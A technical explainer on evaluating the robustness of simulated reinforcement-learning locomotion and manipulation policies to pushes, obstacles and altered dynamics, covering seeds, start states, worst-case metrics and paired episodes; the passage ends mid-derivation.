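# How to test the robustness of simulated control policies to disturbances and obstacles: starting states, episode counts and training seeds

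## What does a robustness test of a simulated control policy measure?

A robustness test of a simulated control policy measures how well a trained controller performs after the tester changes the simulation. For example, the controller might drive a one-legged hopping robot, and the change might be a shove to the torso, a heavier thigh or a block in its path. The tester runs the controller repeatedly in the altered simulator, scores each run and reports the average. What that average measures depends on what the tester held fixed, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two methods.

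### The controller and its task

Reinforcement learning produces these controllers by trial and error. A program acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The standard model of this is the Markov decision process. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor. For a robot, the state consists of the positions and velocities of its parts. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that affects the future. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

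A policy is the learned rule that picks an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution that depends on the state. In continuous control, the action is a list of real numbers. In locomotion tasks built on the physics simulator MuJoCo, these numbers set the torques at the robot's joints.

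Hopper, one of the standard tasks, is a two-dimensional figure with a torso, a thigh, a leg and a foot, and its policy sets three torques to make it hop forward. HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional runner with six torques. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) includes both in a suite of robustness tests. Pusher is a robot arm that must push a puck to a goal, with seven numbers per action. An episode is one run from a starting state to termination or the time limit. In the versions that *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses for its benchmark, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps in Hopper and HalfCheetah and 100 in Pusher. A Hopper step covers 8 milliseconds, so a full episode simulates eight seconds.

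The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Many algorithms discount later rewards during training even when the task has no discount. The guide *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) treats such a discount as an internal setting of the algorithm and recommends scoring with the undiscounted return.

Researchers usually train a policy in the nominal environment, which is the unchanged simulator, and then freeze it so that it stops learning. They then alter the simulator, run episodes and average the returns. In terms of the Markov decision process, this changes the transition function but not the reward function, so the policy is still scored on the original task. Because the policy is frozen, the test measures what Zouitine and colleagues call robustness, where performance holds up without further training, which they distinguish from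 resilience.

Some methods train in environments other than the nominal one. Domain randomization, for instance, draws new physical parameters, such as masses or friction, for each training episode. A later test may then use conditions that the training already covered, and a good score under those conditions doesn't show that the policy can cope with new ones.

### Where the randomness comes from

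Two runs of the same test seldom give the same number. The possible reasons, in the order in which they arise, are these:

1. The training seed is the number that fixes the randomness of one training run. Patterson and colleagues trace the resulting differences to the random initial weights of the neural network and to the stream of data that each learner happens to meet. Another seed gives another policy from the same algorithm, and freezing the policy freezes that luck into it.
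2. The starting state varies between episodes, because the simulator normally draws the initial positions and velocities at random.
3. A stochastic policy draws a fresh action at every step, unless the tester replaces the draw with the policy's average action.
4. The disturbance may have random draws of its own. In one condition Chen and colleagues push Hopper's torso with 60 newtons for 12 steps out of every 250, and the direction of the push is random. They give each disturbance a separate seed so that others can reproduce it.
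5. The simulator may be noisy. Many are not: the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Chen and colleagues add small random errors to positions and velocities at every step in another condition, which they count as a disturbance in its own right.

An evaluation seed fixes whatever varies between test episodes, and is separate from the training seed. If the policy is deterministic, the start never changes, the disturbance has no random part and the simulator has no noise, every episode of that policy is identical, so running a hundred gives no more information than running one. Results can still vary between training seeds, but running more episodes of the same policy can't reveal that variation.

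### One table, four questions

Suppose a team trains K policies with one algorithm, changing only the training seed, and runs each for n episodes under each of D test conditions. A test condition is either the nominal environment or one fully specified disturbance at one size. Let R(k, j, d) be the return of the policy from training seed k in episode j under condition d. The experiment produces a three-way table of K × n × D returns, and any summary in the paper reduces that table to fewer numbers.

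A single reported number can summarize thousands of returns. Chen and colleagues use five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. Their main comparison of methods that learn by interacting with the simulator includes 24 perturbed versions of Hopper, with eight settings each of gravity, body shape and motor strength. This gives 2,400 Hopper returns per algorithm, which the headline chart combines with the returns from five other tasks into a single bar.

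They also describe the 20 episodes as paired. In a paired evaluation, episode j has the same starting state and random draws wherever it appears in the table, so a tester can subtract one entry for episode j from another and study the differences.

*How good is this one policy?* Hold k and d fixed and average over episodes:

$$\bar R(k,d) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R(k,j,d)$$

Someone who plans to install one particular trained controller needs this number. The other training seeds are irrelevant to them because they will never run those policies.

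*How good is the algorithm, on average over training runs?* Now average over k as well:

$$\bar R(d) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar R(k,d)$$

A researcher who claims that one training method beats another needs to test policies from several training seeds. Patterson and colleagues call a single individual an agent and the process that produces many agents an algorithm. An algorithm is like a subspecies of laboratory rat, and an agent is like one rat. Running one rat through a maze many times supports no claim about the subspecies. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes ten training runs of the same algorithm with the same settings, split into two groups of five. The average learning curves of the two groups can look as if they came from different algorithms, and more test episodes per policy would not have prevented this. The number of seeds a comparison needs, and the trade-off between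 seeds and episodes, depend on the variance between seeds and the variance within each policy.

François-Lavet and colleagues define expected return as a function of the state where the policy starts. An ordinary benchmark score averages this function over the distribution of starting states, while a test that begins every episode in the same state estimates its value for that state alone. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) began all 100 test episodes from one fixed state when they added an obstacle to Pusher. Their result holds for that state but may not hold for others.

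*How does it do under the worst disturbance in a set?* The tester takes the minimum return over d instead of fixing d or averaging over it. The minimum can apply to one policy or to an algorithm, and to one start or to many, so a paper could validly report the worst-case return of an algorithm from a single starting state. To interpret that number, a reader needs to know that it is a worst case, that it describes an algorithm, and that it comes from one start.

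### Average case and worst case

The worst-case question has a standard mathematical form, the robust objective. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be a set of dynamics, meaning transition functions that the world might turn out to have. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where π is the policy, T the length of the episode and r the reward. For each candidate policy, find the dynamics in the set that give it the lowest expected return; then choose the policy whose lowest value is highest. A test carries out only the inner half of this, because the policy is already frozen. The expectation also sits inside the minimum. The worst case is therefore the worst disturbance, averaged over episodes, and one unlucky episode under a mild disturbance doesn't count as a worst case.

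The average-case objective replaces the minimum with a second expectation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{P})$ is the uniform distribution over the set, following Zouitine and colleagues. Domain randomization trains policies for this objective, and Eysenbach and Levine distinguish it from robust reinforcement learning.

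The choice of disturbances affects the average and the minimum differently. Adding a gentle disturbance to the set raises the average for most policies but doesn't change the minimum, while a single severe disturbance can determine the minimum alone. Testers therefore need to justify how they weight the disturbances if they report an average, and where they set the limits of the set if they report a minimum.

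A worst-case test also requires a search for the worst disturbance. Zouitine and colleagues test a uniform grid of changed parameters and take the lowest score. Eysenbach and Levine, in a robot peg-insertion task, used an optimisation algorithm to search for the most damaging displacement of the hole. At small displacements, policies from standard training and from their preferred method, which rewards varied actions, both succeeded nearly every time. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres, only the policy rewarded for varied actions still did the task. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) reports both an average over changed parameters and the return of each frozen policy against an adversary newly trained to defeat it. A grid can miss the true minimum and an adversary can fail to learn, so a reported worst case tends to overstate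 the policy's robustness. Sampling noise has the opposite effect, because the lowest of several noisy averages tends to be low partly by chance.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Two algorithms, A and B, each produce three policies. The nominal, push and obstacle columns give each policy's mean return over many episodes with varied starting states.

| Policy | Nominal | Push | Obstacle | Mean of push and obstacle | Lower of push and obstacle |
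|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, seed 1 | 100 | 90 | 20 | 55 | 20 |
| A, seed 2 | 100 | 80 | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| A, seed 3 | 100 | 85 | 25 | 55 | 25 |
| **A, mean of seeds** | **100** | **85** | **25** | **55** | **25** |
| B, seed 1 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| B, seed 2 | 80 | 65 | 5 | 35 | 5 |
| B, seed 3 | 70 | 5 | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| **B, mean of seeds** | **80** | **50** | **40** | **45** | **20** |

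A averages 55 over the two disturbances and B averages 45, while under each algorithm's worst disturbance B scores higher, by 40 to 25. But an engineer who wants to install a single controller would do better with B's first policy than with any policy from A, because its mean and minimum scores are both higher.

The worst-case figure also depends on the order of the calculation. B's 40 comes from averaging over seeds first and then taking the lower column. If we instead take each policy's result under its own worst disturbance and then average, B drops to 20, below A's 25. B's second policy fails at the obstacle and its third fails under the push, and averaging over seeds first combines each failure with the other policies' higher scores on the same disturbance. Papers use "worst-case performance" for either calculation.

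The choice of starting state can reverse the ranking again. Suppose A's average return of 25 with the obstacle comes from returns of 85 in the quarter of starting states where the obstacle is out of the way and 5 in the rest, while B gets 40 from every starting state. A tester who runs every episode from one starting state in that quarter will report that A wins by 85 to 40.

Published results show the same kind of reversal. Zouitine and colleagues compared TD3, a standard algorithm trained only on the reference physics, with domain randomization and with M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks unfavourable physical parameters. They used ten training seeds, with five episodes per seed in each test environment, and rescaled the scores so that TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. Over five tasks, domain randomization was behind M2TD3 in the worst case, at 0.52, and ahead on average,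 at 1.68. The pooled worst-case gap is weak evidence, because the reported spreads are about twice as large as the gap. The reversal is much clearer for Ant, a four-legged robot whose torso and front-leg masses varied. Domain randomization scored 0.06 in the worst case and 1.65 on average, against 1.0 for M2TD3 on both measures, and no spread exceeded 0.27. HalfCheetah shows no reversal. Domain randomization was level or slightly ahead in the worst case and far ahead on average, perhaps, as Zouitine and colleagues suggest, because that robot is stable enough that training for the worst case gains little.

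The same experiment included RARL, an older method that also trains against an adversary. RARL scored 0.33 in the worst case, compared with 0 for plain TD3, but its average score of −0.3 was lower than TD3's. Zouitine and colleagues take this as a sign that robust training can yield policies of little practical use. That conclusion is fair if the extreme masses and frictions are rare in practice, but less so if one fall destroys the robot, because an operator might then accept a lower average return for a better worst case.

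## How are mid-episode disturbances and added obstacles put into a simulated task?

A tester can disturb a simulated robot by applying an outside force to part of it for a few steps and letting the simulator compute the resulting motion. A cruder method is to overwrite the state between two steps, for instance by moving a puck 5 centimetres to the left or adding 1 metre per second to the robot's sideways velocity. To add an obstacle, the tester puts an extra solid shape that other bodies can hit into the scene model, usually before the episode begins. The tester can also leave the simulated world unchanged and alter the commands sent to the motors or the measurements sent to the policy.

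Each of these has its own settings, and a phrase like "random pushes" in a paper gives none of them.

### What a reader needs to repeat a test

Chen and colleagues specify every disturbance in RobustRLlib with seven items. The right-hand column fills them in for the push to Hopper's torso.

| Item | What it fixes | The push |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Where the change enters: dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, timing, or the appearance and layout of the scene | Dynamics |
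| Factor | Which quantity changes | Outside force on the torso |
| Mode | How the tester builds the change: a random draw, an attack computed against the policy, a set value, a change over time, or a stack of several | Change over time |
| Magnitude | How far the quantity departs from its nominal value | 60 newtons |
| Resampling rule | When the random parts change: every step, every episode, every event or never | New random sign for each push |
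| Schedule | When the disturbance is active | 12 steps in every 250 |
| Seed | Which random draws occur | The disturbance's own random stream |

At 8 milliseconds per step, each push lasts 96 milliseconds and a new one begins every 2 seconds. The change in the robot's momentum depends on force times duration, which is the impulse:

$$J = F\,\Delta t = 60 \times 0.096 = 5.76 \text{ newton-seconds}$$

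Chen and colleagues' table of settings doesn't give the step at which the first push starts, so a full episode of 1,000 steps could have four pushes if the first comes at step 0, or three if it comes at step 250. The table also omits the axis of the force, although for a robot that moves in a vertical plane a random sign presumably means forwards or backwards. Their code should settle both points, but someone working only from the paper would have to guess. In a separate test that combines several disturbances, they push harder and less often, with 119 newtons for 10 steps in every 625, or 9.5 newton-seconds per push.

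The impulse of a push, J, is its force multiplied by its duration, so a figure in newtons means little without the duration. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pushes a legged robot's trunk with 50 to 300 newtons for 0.1 seconds, an impulse of 5 to 30 newton-seconds. *HWC-Loco* (2025) applies random forces of up to 200 newtons to each link of a humanoid. In one variant the force lasts 0.5 seconds, which at the maximum force gives a single link 100 newton-seconds. Other papers give the push as a change in velocity, which converts to impulse through J = mΔv. Adding 0.5 metres per second to the whole body of a 70-kilogram humanoid takes 35 newton-seconds.

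Whether a robot recovers also depends on the direction of the push. *LocoWM* (2026) maps success over push direction and force, and shows recoveries from 150-newton pushes in eight directions, 45 degrees apart and measured relative to the robot's body. *ADP* (2026) reports a separate success rate for each of four directions. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a script that merged directions. It found the largest push that caused no falls in at least one direction, which hid the fact that 38% of robots fell under a push from another side. To claim that a robot survives pushes from every direction, the tester has to report the result for the worst direction.

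Setting the disturbance size to zero is a useful check on the code, because the returns should then match those from the nominal environment if the starting states and random draws are the same.

### Blocks and a displaced puck

Two protocols from 2020 and 2021 show how much these settings affect a result. Both came from work on policies that can do a task in more than one way.

Eysenbach and Levine studied maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for varied actions to the reward:

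$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}_\pi[a_t \mid s_t]\right]$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over actions, and the entropy coefficient α sets the weight of entropy in the training objective. They proved that training with this entropy term maximises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of altered dynamics, and that this set is larger for policies with more entropy. The proof requires a modified, more pessimistic reward. They describe Pusher in their tests as the standard task and mention no such modification, so the tests bear more on the general idea than on the theorem.

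For the obstacle test, Eysenbach and Levine trained on Pusher without obstacles, using α = 0.01 for the maximum entropy method and α = 0.00001 for the standard one. They then added three blocks, each 3 centimetres wide, centred at (0.32, −0.20), (0.35, −0.23) and (0.38, −0.26). If the coordinates are in metres and the blocks are square, they touch at their corners and form a diagonal barrier about 13 centimetres long. The barrier lies across the direct route, roughly along the perpendicular bisector of the line from the puck's start to the goal. They ran 100 episodes of 100 steps for each method, all from one starting state.

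The standard policy almost always pushed the puck into the blocks, while the maximum entropy policy often got it past them. Neither policy could detect the blocks, because a frozen policy has no input for an object that wasn't in training. The maximum entropy policy had learned many routes to the goal, and some of them happened to miss the blocks.

Eysenbach and Levine are slightly unclear about what the standard method was. They name TD3 in the main text, but in the appendix they write that they ran the same implementation of soft actor-critic (SAC), a common maximum entropy algorithm, for both methods and only changed α. If the appendix is right, the comparison is cleaner than the main text suggests, since the methods differ in one setting.

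A simpler two-dimensional navigation task with an L-shaped obstacle tested whether adding any random noise to a policy's actions would be enough. The standard policy always hit the obstacle. With random noise added, it could get round, but it also strayed into areas that carry a large penalty. The maximum entropy policy often got round, and it varied its actions less early in the route, near the penalty areas.

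The displacement test had no blocks. At step 20, it moved the puck a set distance in a direction drawn uniformly from the full circle. Each policy ran for 100 episodes of 151 steps at each distance. The policies were trained with different entropy coefficients, but neither the text nor the appendix gives the values. All did well with no displacement, and only the policy with the largest coefficient still did well at larger distances. According to the appendix, the disturbance overwrites the puck's position, although the figure caption describes it as "random external forces". A real force would act through the puck's mass and friction over several steps. Some of the random directions also move the puck towards the goal, so the average return at a given distance includes episodes that the displacement made easier as well as ones it made harder.

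Eysenbach and Levine report using five training seeds for a test with altered masses and another with altered rewards. They don't give the number of seeds for the obstacle or displacement tests, so the 100 episodes may all come from one trained policy per setting. If so, the episodes are weak evidence about the training methods.

### Five policies and one trial each

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) makes the choice of routes explicit. Its method, SMERL, trains one network to behave as several policies, depending on an extra input called the latent variable, which stays fixed throughout an episode. Training adds a bonus to the reward when a classifier can tell the policies apart by the states they visit, but only if the return is within a set margin of what ordinary SAC achieves.

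The experiments used five latent policies and three robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. HalfCheetah had to reach a goal 3 units ahead within 500 steps. The other two had 200 steps and a reward for speed that stopped rising at 5 units.

| Disturbance | HalfCheetah | Walker2d and Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, height 0 to 0.6 | At position 0.001 | At position 2.5 |
| Force at the fifth joint, steps 10 to 15 | 0 to −1,900 | 0 to −190 |
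| Motor failure from step 10, lasting 0 to 100 steps | Four of six motors give no torque | Two motors give no torque (of six in Walker2d, three in Hopper) |

In each disturbed environment, the tester runs every latent policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. That policy then runs for five more episodes, and its score is the average return over those five. The reruns matter because the highest return from five single trials is usually partly luck. Kumar and colleagues used each policy's mean action instead of a random draw and averaged the results over three training seeds.

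This is an easier test than Eysenbach and Levine's, because SMERL gets five tries in the disturbed environment before scoring starts. Kumar and colleagues gave the same five tries to a version of SAC with five latent policies, which makes it the fairest comparison. Ordinary SAC and RARL had only one policy each, so they had none to choose between. SMERL did at least as well as both versions of SAC in every environment and under all three kinds of disturbance, but all methods failed in most environments once the disturbance was large. On Walker2d, a cruder mixture that always adds the bonus for distinct behaviour beat SMERL when the motors failed and did somewhat better with the obstacle.

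Results from one training seed show why it helps to choose among policies. Under a force of 300 on HalfCheetah, the five policies' returns ranged from −223 to −1,239, and the policy that did best without a force came second to last. Kumar and colleagues chose SMERL's two main settings by testing one seed on HalfCheetah with an obstacle of height 0.2, which is within the range they later tested. They tuned RARL on the same obstacle, so the tuning didn't favor either method, but HalfCheetah's obstacle results are not a test on unseen conditions.

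Later work complicates the idea that variety brings robustness. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) rewards nearly the opposite, adding a bonus to SAC for trajectories whose states and actions are easy to predict from what came before, such as a clean periodic gait. It reports better robustness than SAC to noisy observations, noisy actions and changed dynamics. These findings may not conflict with the earlier ones, since a steady gait could help against noise, while a blocked route calls for an alternative. Chen and colleagues (2026) used SAC as one of their standard baselines for the robust methods.

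Most of the newer work on the tests themselves concerns pushes, and in particular when they arrive.

### A push that always lands in the same part of the stride

How easily a push topples a walking robot depends on where the robot is in its stride. If all episodes start the same way and the push comes at the same time in each, every push hits at about the same point in the stride.

Bora ran into this with a simulated humanoid. The script reset all the robots together, waited a fixed time and pushed. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side felled 88% of the robots, and a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side felled 50%. More robots wouldn't have helped. If P is the length of the stride and φ is the point in it at which the push lands, the measured fall rate settles on

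$$p(\text{fall} \mid \phi_0) \quad \text{instead of} \quad \frac{1}{P}\int_0^P p(\text{fall} \mid \phi)\,d\phi$$

where $\phi_0$ is whichever point the fixed time happened to hit.

Bora then drew each robot's push time at random from a one-second window. Averaged over four directions, the fall rates while walking became 3%, 27%, 35% and 47% for pushes of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres per second, and an apparent difference between left and right disappeared. These results come from one policy on one simulated robot, in a single-author preprint, but the mechanism doesn't depend on that robot. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* had already randomised the push time, between 2.5 and 3.5 seconds, explicitly to avoid bias from particular postures.

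The width of the window also affects the measured fall rate. Suppose a stride takes 0.8 seconds and the robot falls only if the push lands in one 0.2-second part of it. The true fall rate is 25%. With a fixed push time, the measured rate is 0% or 100%. A one-second window covers one 0.2-second part of the stride twice, and if that is the dangerous part, the measured rate is 40%. A window of 0.8 or 1.6 seconds gives 25%, because it covers whole strides. When the stride duration is unknown or differs between policies, a window several strides long keeps the error small.

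SMERL's force always arrives at steps 10 to 15, so its results apply to disturbances during the first strides. Chen and colleagues' 60-newton push repeats every 250 steps. A Hopper policy that takes 50 steps per hop would be pushed at the same point in its hop each time, unless earlier pushes had shifted its rhythm. Their combined test avoids this by drawing a new start time for every episode.

A paired evaluation can still use random push times if the tester draws them once and gives every policy the same list. Each push then comes at the same time for every policy, but at a different point in the stride, because the policies move differently.

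### Episodes that never meet the disturbance

Suppose two policies run for 100 episodes each, with a push at step 250. Policy A is upright at step 250 every time and survives the push in 60 episodes. Policy B falls before step 250 in 50 episodes and survives the push in 40 of the other 50. The overall success rate is 60% for A and 40% for B, but among episodes that reached the push it is 60% for A and 80% for B. The 80% covers only B's good runs, perhaps those with easy starting states, so it can't replace the overall rate. However, the overall rate alone doesn't show that 50 of B's 60 failures happened before the push. A paper should give the number of episodes run, the number that reached the disturbance and the number that survived it.

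Repeated pushes create a further imbalance, because a better policy stays up longer and is pushed more times. If the onset of the 119-newton push is uniform over the 625-step cycle, a policy that always falls at step 300 will be pushed in 48% of its episodes. One that lasts all 1,000 steps will be pushed at least once in every episode and twice in 60% of them. Falls per push therefore measure push resistance better here than falls per episode.

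A policy's return can stay the same at every obstacle height because the robot never reaches the obstacle. A walker that falls over after 1 metre gets the same return whether the obstacle 2.5 metres ahead is low or high, so a plot of return against height would make it look perfectly robust. Kumar and colleagues' results include a flat curve that is hard to interpret. The best of SMERL's five HalfCheetah policies returned −72 with no obstacle and between −68 and −74 at heights from 0.1 to 0.5. The robot may have climbed over every obstacle, but the obstacle's position, 0.001, is almost exactly where the robot starts, and returns alone can't show whether it got in the way. Counting the episodes with contact would show whether the robot touched it.

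Recovery time has a similar problem, since a robot that falls has no recovery time to report. If the tester leaves out the falls, the average covers only the episodes in which the robot recovered. *ADP* assigns every fall a fixed penalty for recovery time and velocity error. This keeps the falls in the average, but the size of the penalty then affects the comparison, so readers also need the success rate and the penalty.

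### An obstacle on one method's favourite route

Eysenbach and Levine put their blocks across the direct route, which a policy with no reason to vary would naturally take. This placement may have affected their result, as a simple example illustrates. Three routes to a goal are equally good. One policy always takes the middle route, and another picks each route a third of the time. Neither can see the obstacle. The table gives their success rates with one route blocked.

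| Blocked route | Always takes the middle | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 100% | 67% |
| Middle | 0% | 67% |
| Right | 100% | 67% |
| Mean | 67% | 67% |
| Minimum | 0% | 67% |

Blocking only the middle gives the varied policy a huge advantage, while blocking only the left gives the other policy the advantage. The two policies do equally well on average, but the varied policy does better in the worst case, which is what Eysenbach and Levine's theory is about. Their placement is therefore reasonable for a worst-case claim, as long as each policy faces its own worst placement, which one fixed barrier doesn't guarantee.

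The tester can fix this by choosing a grid of positions before looking at any trajectories, testing every policy on all of them, and reporting the mean and the minimum. For a claim about the worst case, the tester can search for each policy's worst position separately, as Eysenbach and Levine did with the hole in their peg-insertion task.

### A disturbance that no policy could survive

If every method fails, the task may have become impossible. In the peg-insertion test, neither method succeeded once the hole had moved more than 2 centimetres. Showing whether any controller could succeed would require a policy trained at those distances.

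Kumar and colleagues' force tests include a case that looks hopeless and one that is clearly solvable. HalfCheetah's reward at each step is minus its distance from the goal, so a robot that never left the start would score −3 at each of 500 steps, or −1,500 in total. Under a force of 900, all five SMERL policies scored between −1,238 and −1,425, not much better than standing still. The tests went up to 1,900, and at such sizes a small gap between methods is almost no evidence of a difference in robustness. For Hopper under a force of 90, two of the five policies scored about 633 and 635, as good as their scores without any force. Since that force is survivable, the policy that dropped from 664 to 191 has a real weakness.

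When no tested policy succeeds, the tester can train a reference policy in the disturbed task and run it through the same test. If it does well, the condition is solvable, but it may also fail in a solvable condition because the algorithm didn't learn how to handle it. The disturbances should start at random times during training too. If a push always comes at step 250, the reference policy can learn to prepare for it, and its score would then be too high a standard for policies that can't anticipate the push.

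The reference also gives a better scale for measuring how much performance a policy keeps. Suppose a frozen policy scores 1,000 in the nominal environment and 400 in the disturbed one, where doing nothing scores 100 and the reference scores 500. Above the floor of 100, the policy has kept a third of its nominal performance ((400 − 100)/(1,000 − 100)) but three quarters of what was achievable under the disturbance ((400 − 100)/(500 − 100)).

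In a related comparison for Walker2d, Kumar and colleagues took the optimal policy for each disturbed task and measured how far its return in the undisturbed task fell below the optimum. The larger the gap, the worse SMERL did under that disturbance. This fits their account of SMERL, which can only choose among behaviours that already work well in training. If a disturbance requires very different behaviour, none of the five policies will have it.

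### A change in what the policy sees

In Eysenbach and Levine's button-press test, a robot arm must press a button on a box. In the main text, they write that they moved the box closer to the robot or further away, and they present the result as robustness to changed dynamics. In the appendix, they write that they modified the observations so that the button appeared in a different place. They used 10 episodes of at most 151 steps, with α = 10 for the maximum entropy method and α = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for the standard one, and again they don't state the number of training seeds. The maximum entropy policy was more robust.

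If the appendix is accurate, the button never moved, and this was a test of false measurements. Whether the button moves or only its measured position changes can reverse the ranking of two policies when the shift is larger than the button. For example, one policy might reach exactly for where the button appears to be, while the other ignores the measurement and always presses the place it learned in training.

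| What the tester shifts | Follows the measurement | Always presses the old place |
|---|---|---|
| Box and measurement together | Succeeds | Fails |
| Measurement only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Box only | Fails | Fails |

A policy whose actions depend little on the button's measured position can do well when that measurement is false, but it would fail if the box really moved. Eysenbach and Levine attribute the result to the many arm poses that the maximum entropy policy had learned for pressing the button. They may be right, but this test can't distinguish between the two explanations, whereas running the policies with the box and the measurement shifted together would.

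In RobustRLlib's terms, the source of this disturbance is observation, not dynamics. A tester can confirm this by logging the simulator's true state alongside the policy's input. If the true button position matches training and only the input differs, the policy has faced a sensor error.

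## Should every test episode start from the same state?

Test episodes usually shouldn't all start from the same state. To find out how a policy copes with a disturbance in general, a tester should run it from many starting states, using the same set for every policy and test condition. Eysenbach and Levine fixed the start in their obstacle test "to decrease the variance in the results". A fixed start does reduce variance, but the results then estimate the return only from that start.

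Fixing the start also kept the obstacle in the puck's way. At each reset, the standard Pusher task puts the puck somewhere in a 30 by 40 centimetre area, more than 17 centimetres from the goal. The blocks lay across the direct route from one position, so they might not have blocked the puck if it had started elsewhere. A tester who wants varied starts can recompute the block positions for each one.

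### What a fixed start does to the error

A tester can use a single fixed start, new random starts for every test, or a bank of starts. A bank is a list of m starts that the tester draws once and reuses for all policies and conditions.

For one policy under one condition, let V(s) be the expected return from start s. The variance of a single return R then splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(R) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_s[V(s)]}_{\sigma_S^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s[\operatorname{Var}(R \mid s)]}_{\sigma_E^2}$$

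The start-state variance $\sigma_S^2$ measures how much the expected return depends on where the episode begins. The remaining variance, $\sigma_E^2$, comes from whatever varies between episodes with the same start, such as sampled actions or the direction of a random push. Suppose $\sigma_S$ is 640 and $\sigma_E$ is 480, so the overall standard deviation is 800. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the average return over 100 episodes and the policy's true average over all starts.

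| Design | Variance of the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen start, run 100 times | $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2/100$ | 642 |
| Bank of 20 starts, five episodes each | $\sigma_S^2/20 + \sigma_E^2/100$ | 151 |
| Bank of 100 starts, one episode each | $(\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2)/100$ | 80 |
| 100 fresh random starts | $(\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_E^2)/100$ | 80 |

A team that used one start would calculate a standard error of 480/√100 = 48 from its own data. That figure is correct for the chosen start, but it is too small by a factor of 13 as a margin of error for the task, because it leaves out the variance between start states, which still affects the team's estimate.

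For a single policy, a bank of 100 starts gives no more precise an estimate than 100 fresh ones. Running each start several times is wasteful unless the tester wants to estimate $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ separately. One fixed start is the right choice when the tester wants to know how the policy performs from that start, as with a factory arm that always returns to the same pose before each job.

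Fresh starts also have a drawback, because the same policies can score differently each time they are tested. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained 12 policies per setting and averaged scores over 20 test episodes, with starts drawn from the same distribution as in training but with different seeds. For Walker2d, they list the undisturbed score of normally trained policies four times, once for each kind of disturbance they tested. The four scores are 3,724, 3,679, 3,756 and 3,725. If the same 12 policies produced all four, the range of about 78 points comes entirely from the draw of test episodes. One of the training effects they studied, in a test with environmental noise, was only 92 points. With a fixed bank of starts and a repeatable simulator, deterministic policies would have scored the same all four times.

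### When 100 episodes amount to one

If every episode starts from the same state and nothing else is random, a deterministic policy repeats the same episode, so the standard error of its results is zero no matter how many episodes the tester runs. A stochastic policy's episodes still vary because its actions are random, so they provide a real sample.

Eysenbach and Levine's comparison of a standard policy with a maximum entropy policy is close to this case. They describe the standard policy as always taking the same route, so its 100 episodes are roughly one collision counted 100 times, whereas the maximum entropy policy makes a different attempt in each episode.

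Suppose a deterministic policy gets past an obstacle from 40% of starting states and hits it from the rest, while a stochastic policy gets past in 60% of episodes from every starting state. Over many starting states, the stochastic policy does better, succeeding in 60% of episodes against 40%. But a tester who uses only one starting state, chosen at random, has a 40% chance of picking one where the deterministic policy does better, by 100% to 60%. Running more episodes from that state would only make the wrong result look more certain.

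Testers can often choose whether a policy is deterministic at test time. Many algorithms train a network that outputs a mean and a spread for each action, and the policy is deterministic if the tester always uses the mean.

The choice between sampled and mean actions matters a great deal for the obstacle test. The maximum entropy policy takes varied routes because it samples its actions, so using the mean would leave it with one route from each start. Eysenbach and Levine must have sampled, because with a fixed start, fixed blocks and a simulator that adds no noise, nothing else could have sent the puck along different routes. SMERL keeps its variety under mean actions because it comes from the latent variable.

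In a push test, sampling actions may instead hurt performance, because a badly timed random torque can topple a robot that the mean action would have kept upright. The sensible default is to choose actions the same way the policy would in use. A paper has to state whether each policy sampled its actions or used the mean. If one method samples and another uses the mean, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the action rule. Reporting results under both rules for every method would separate the two effects.

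### Subtracting matched episodes

Most robustness claims are comparisons, either of two policies under the same disturbance or of one policy with and without it. This is where a bank is worth having. Let $X_j$ and $Y_j$ be the two returns from start j, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation r, and let $D_j = X_j - Y_j$. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(D_j) = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2$$

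and because the n starts are independent draws, the variance of the average difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar D) = \frac{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}{n}$$

With separate random starts for X and Y, the correlation is zero and the last term disappears. Take both standard deviations as 800 and n as 20. The standard error without pairing is

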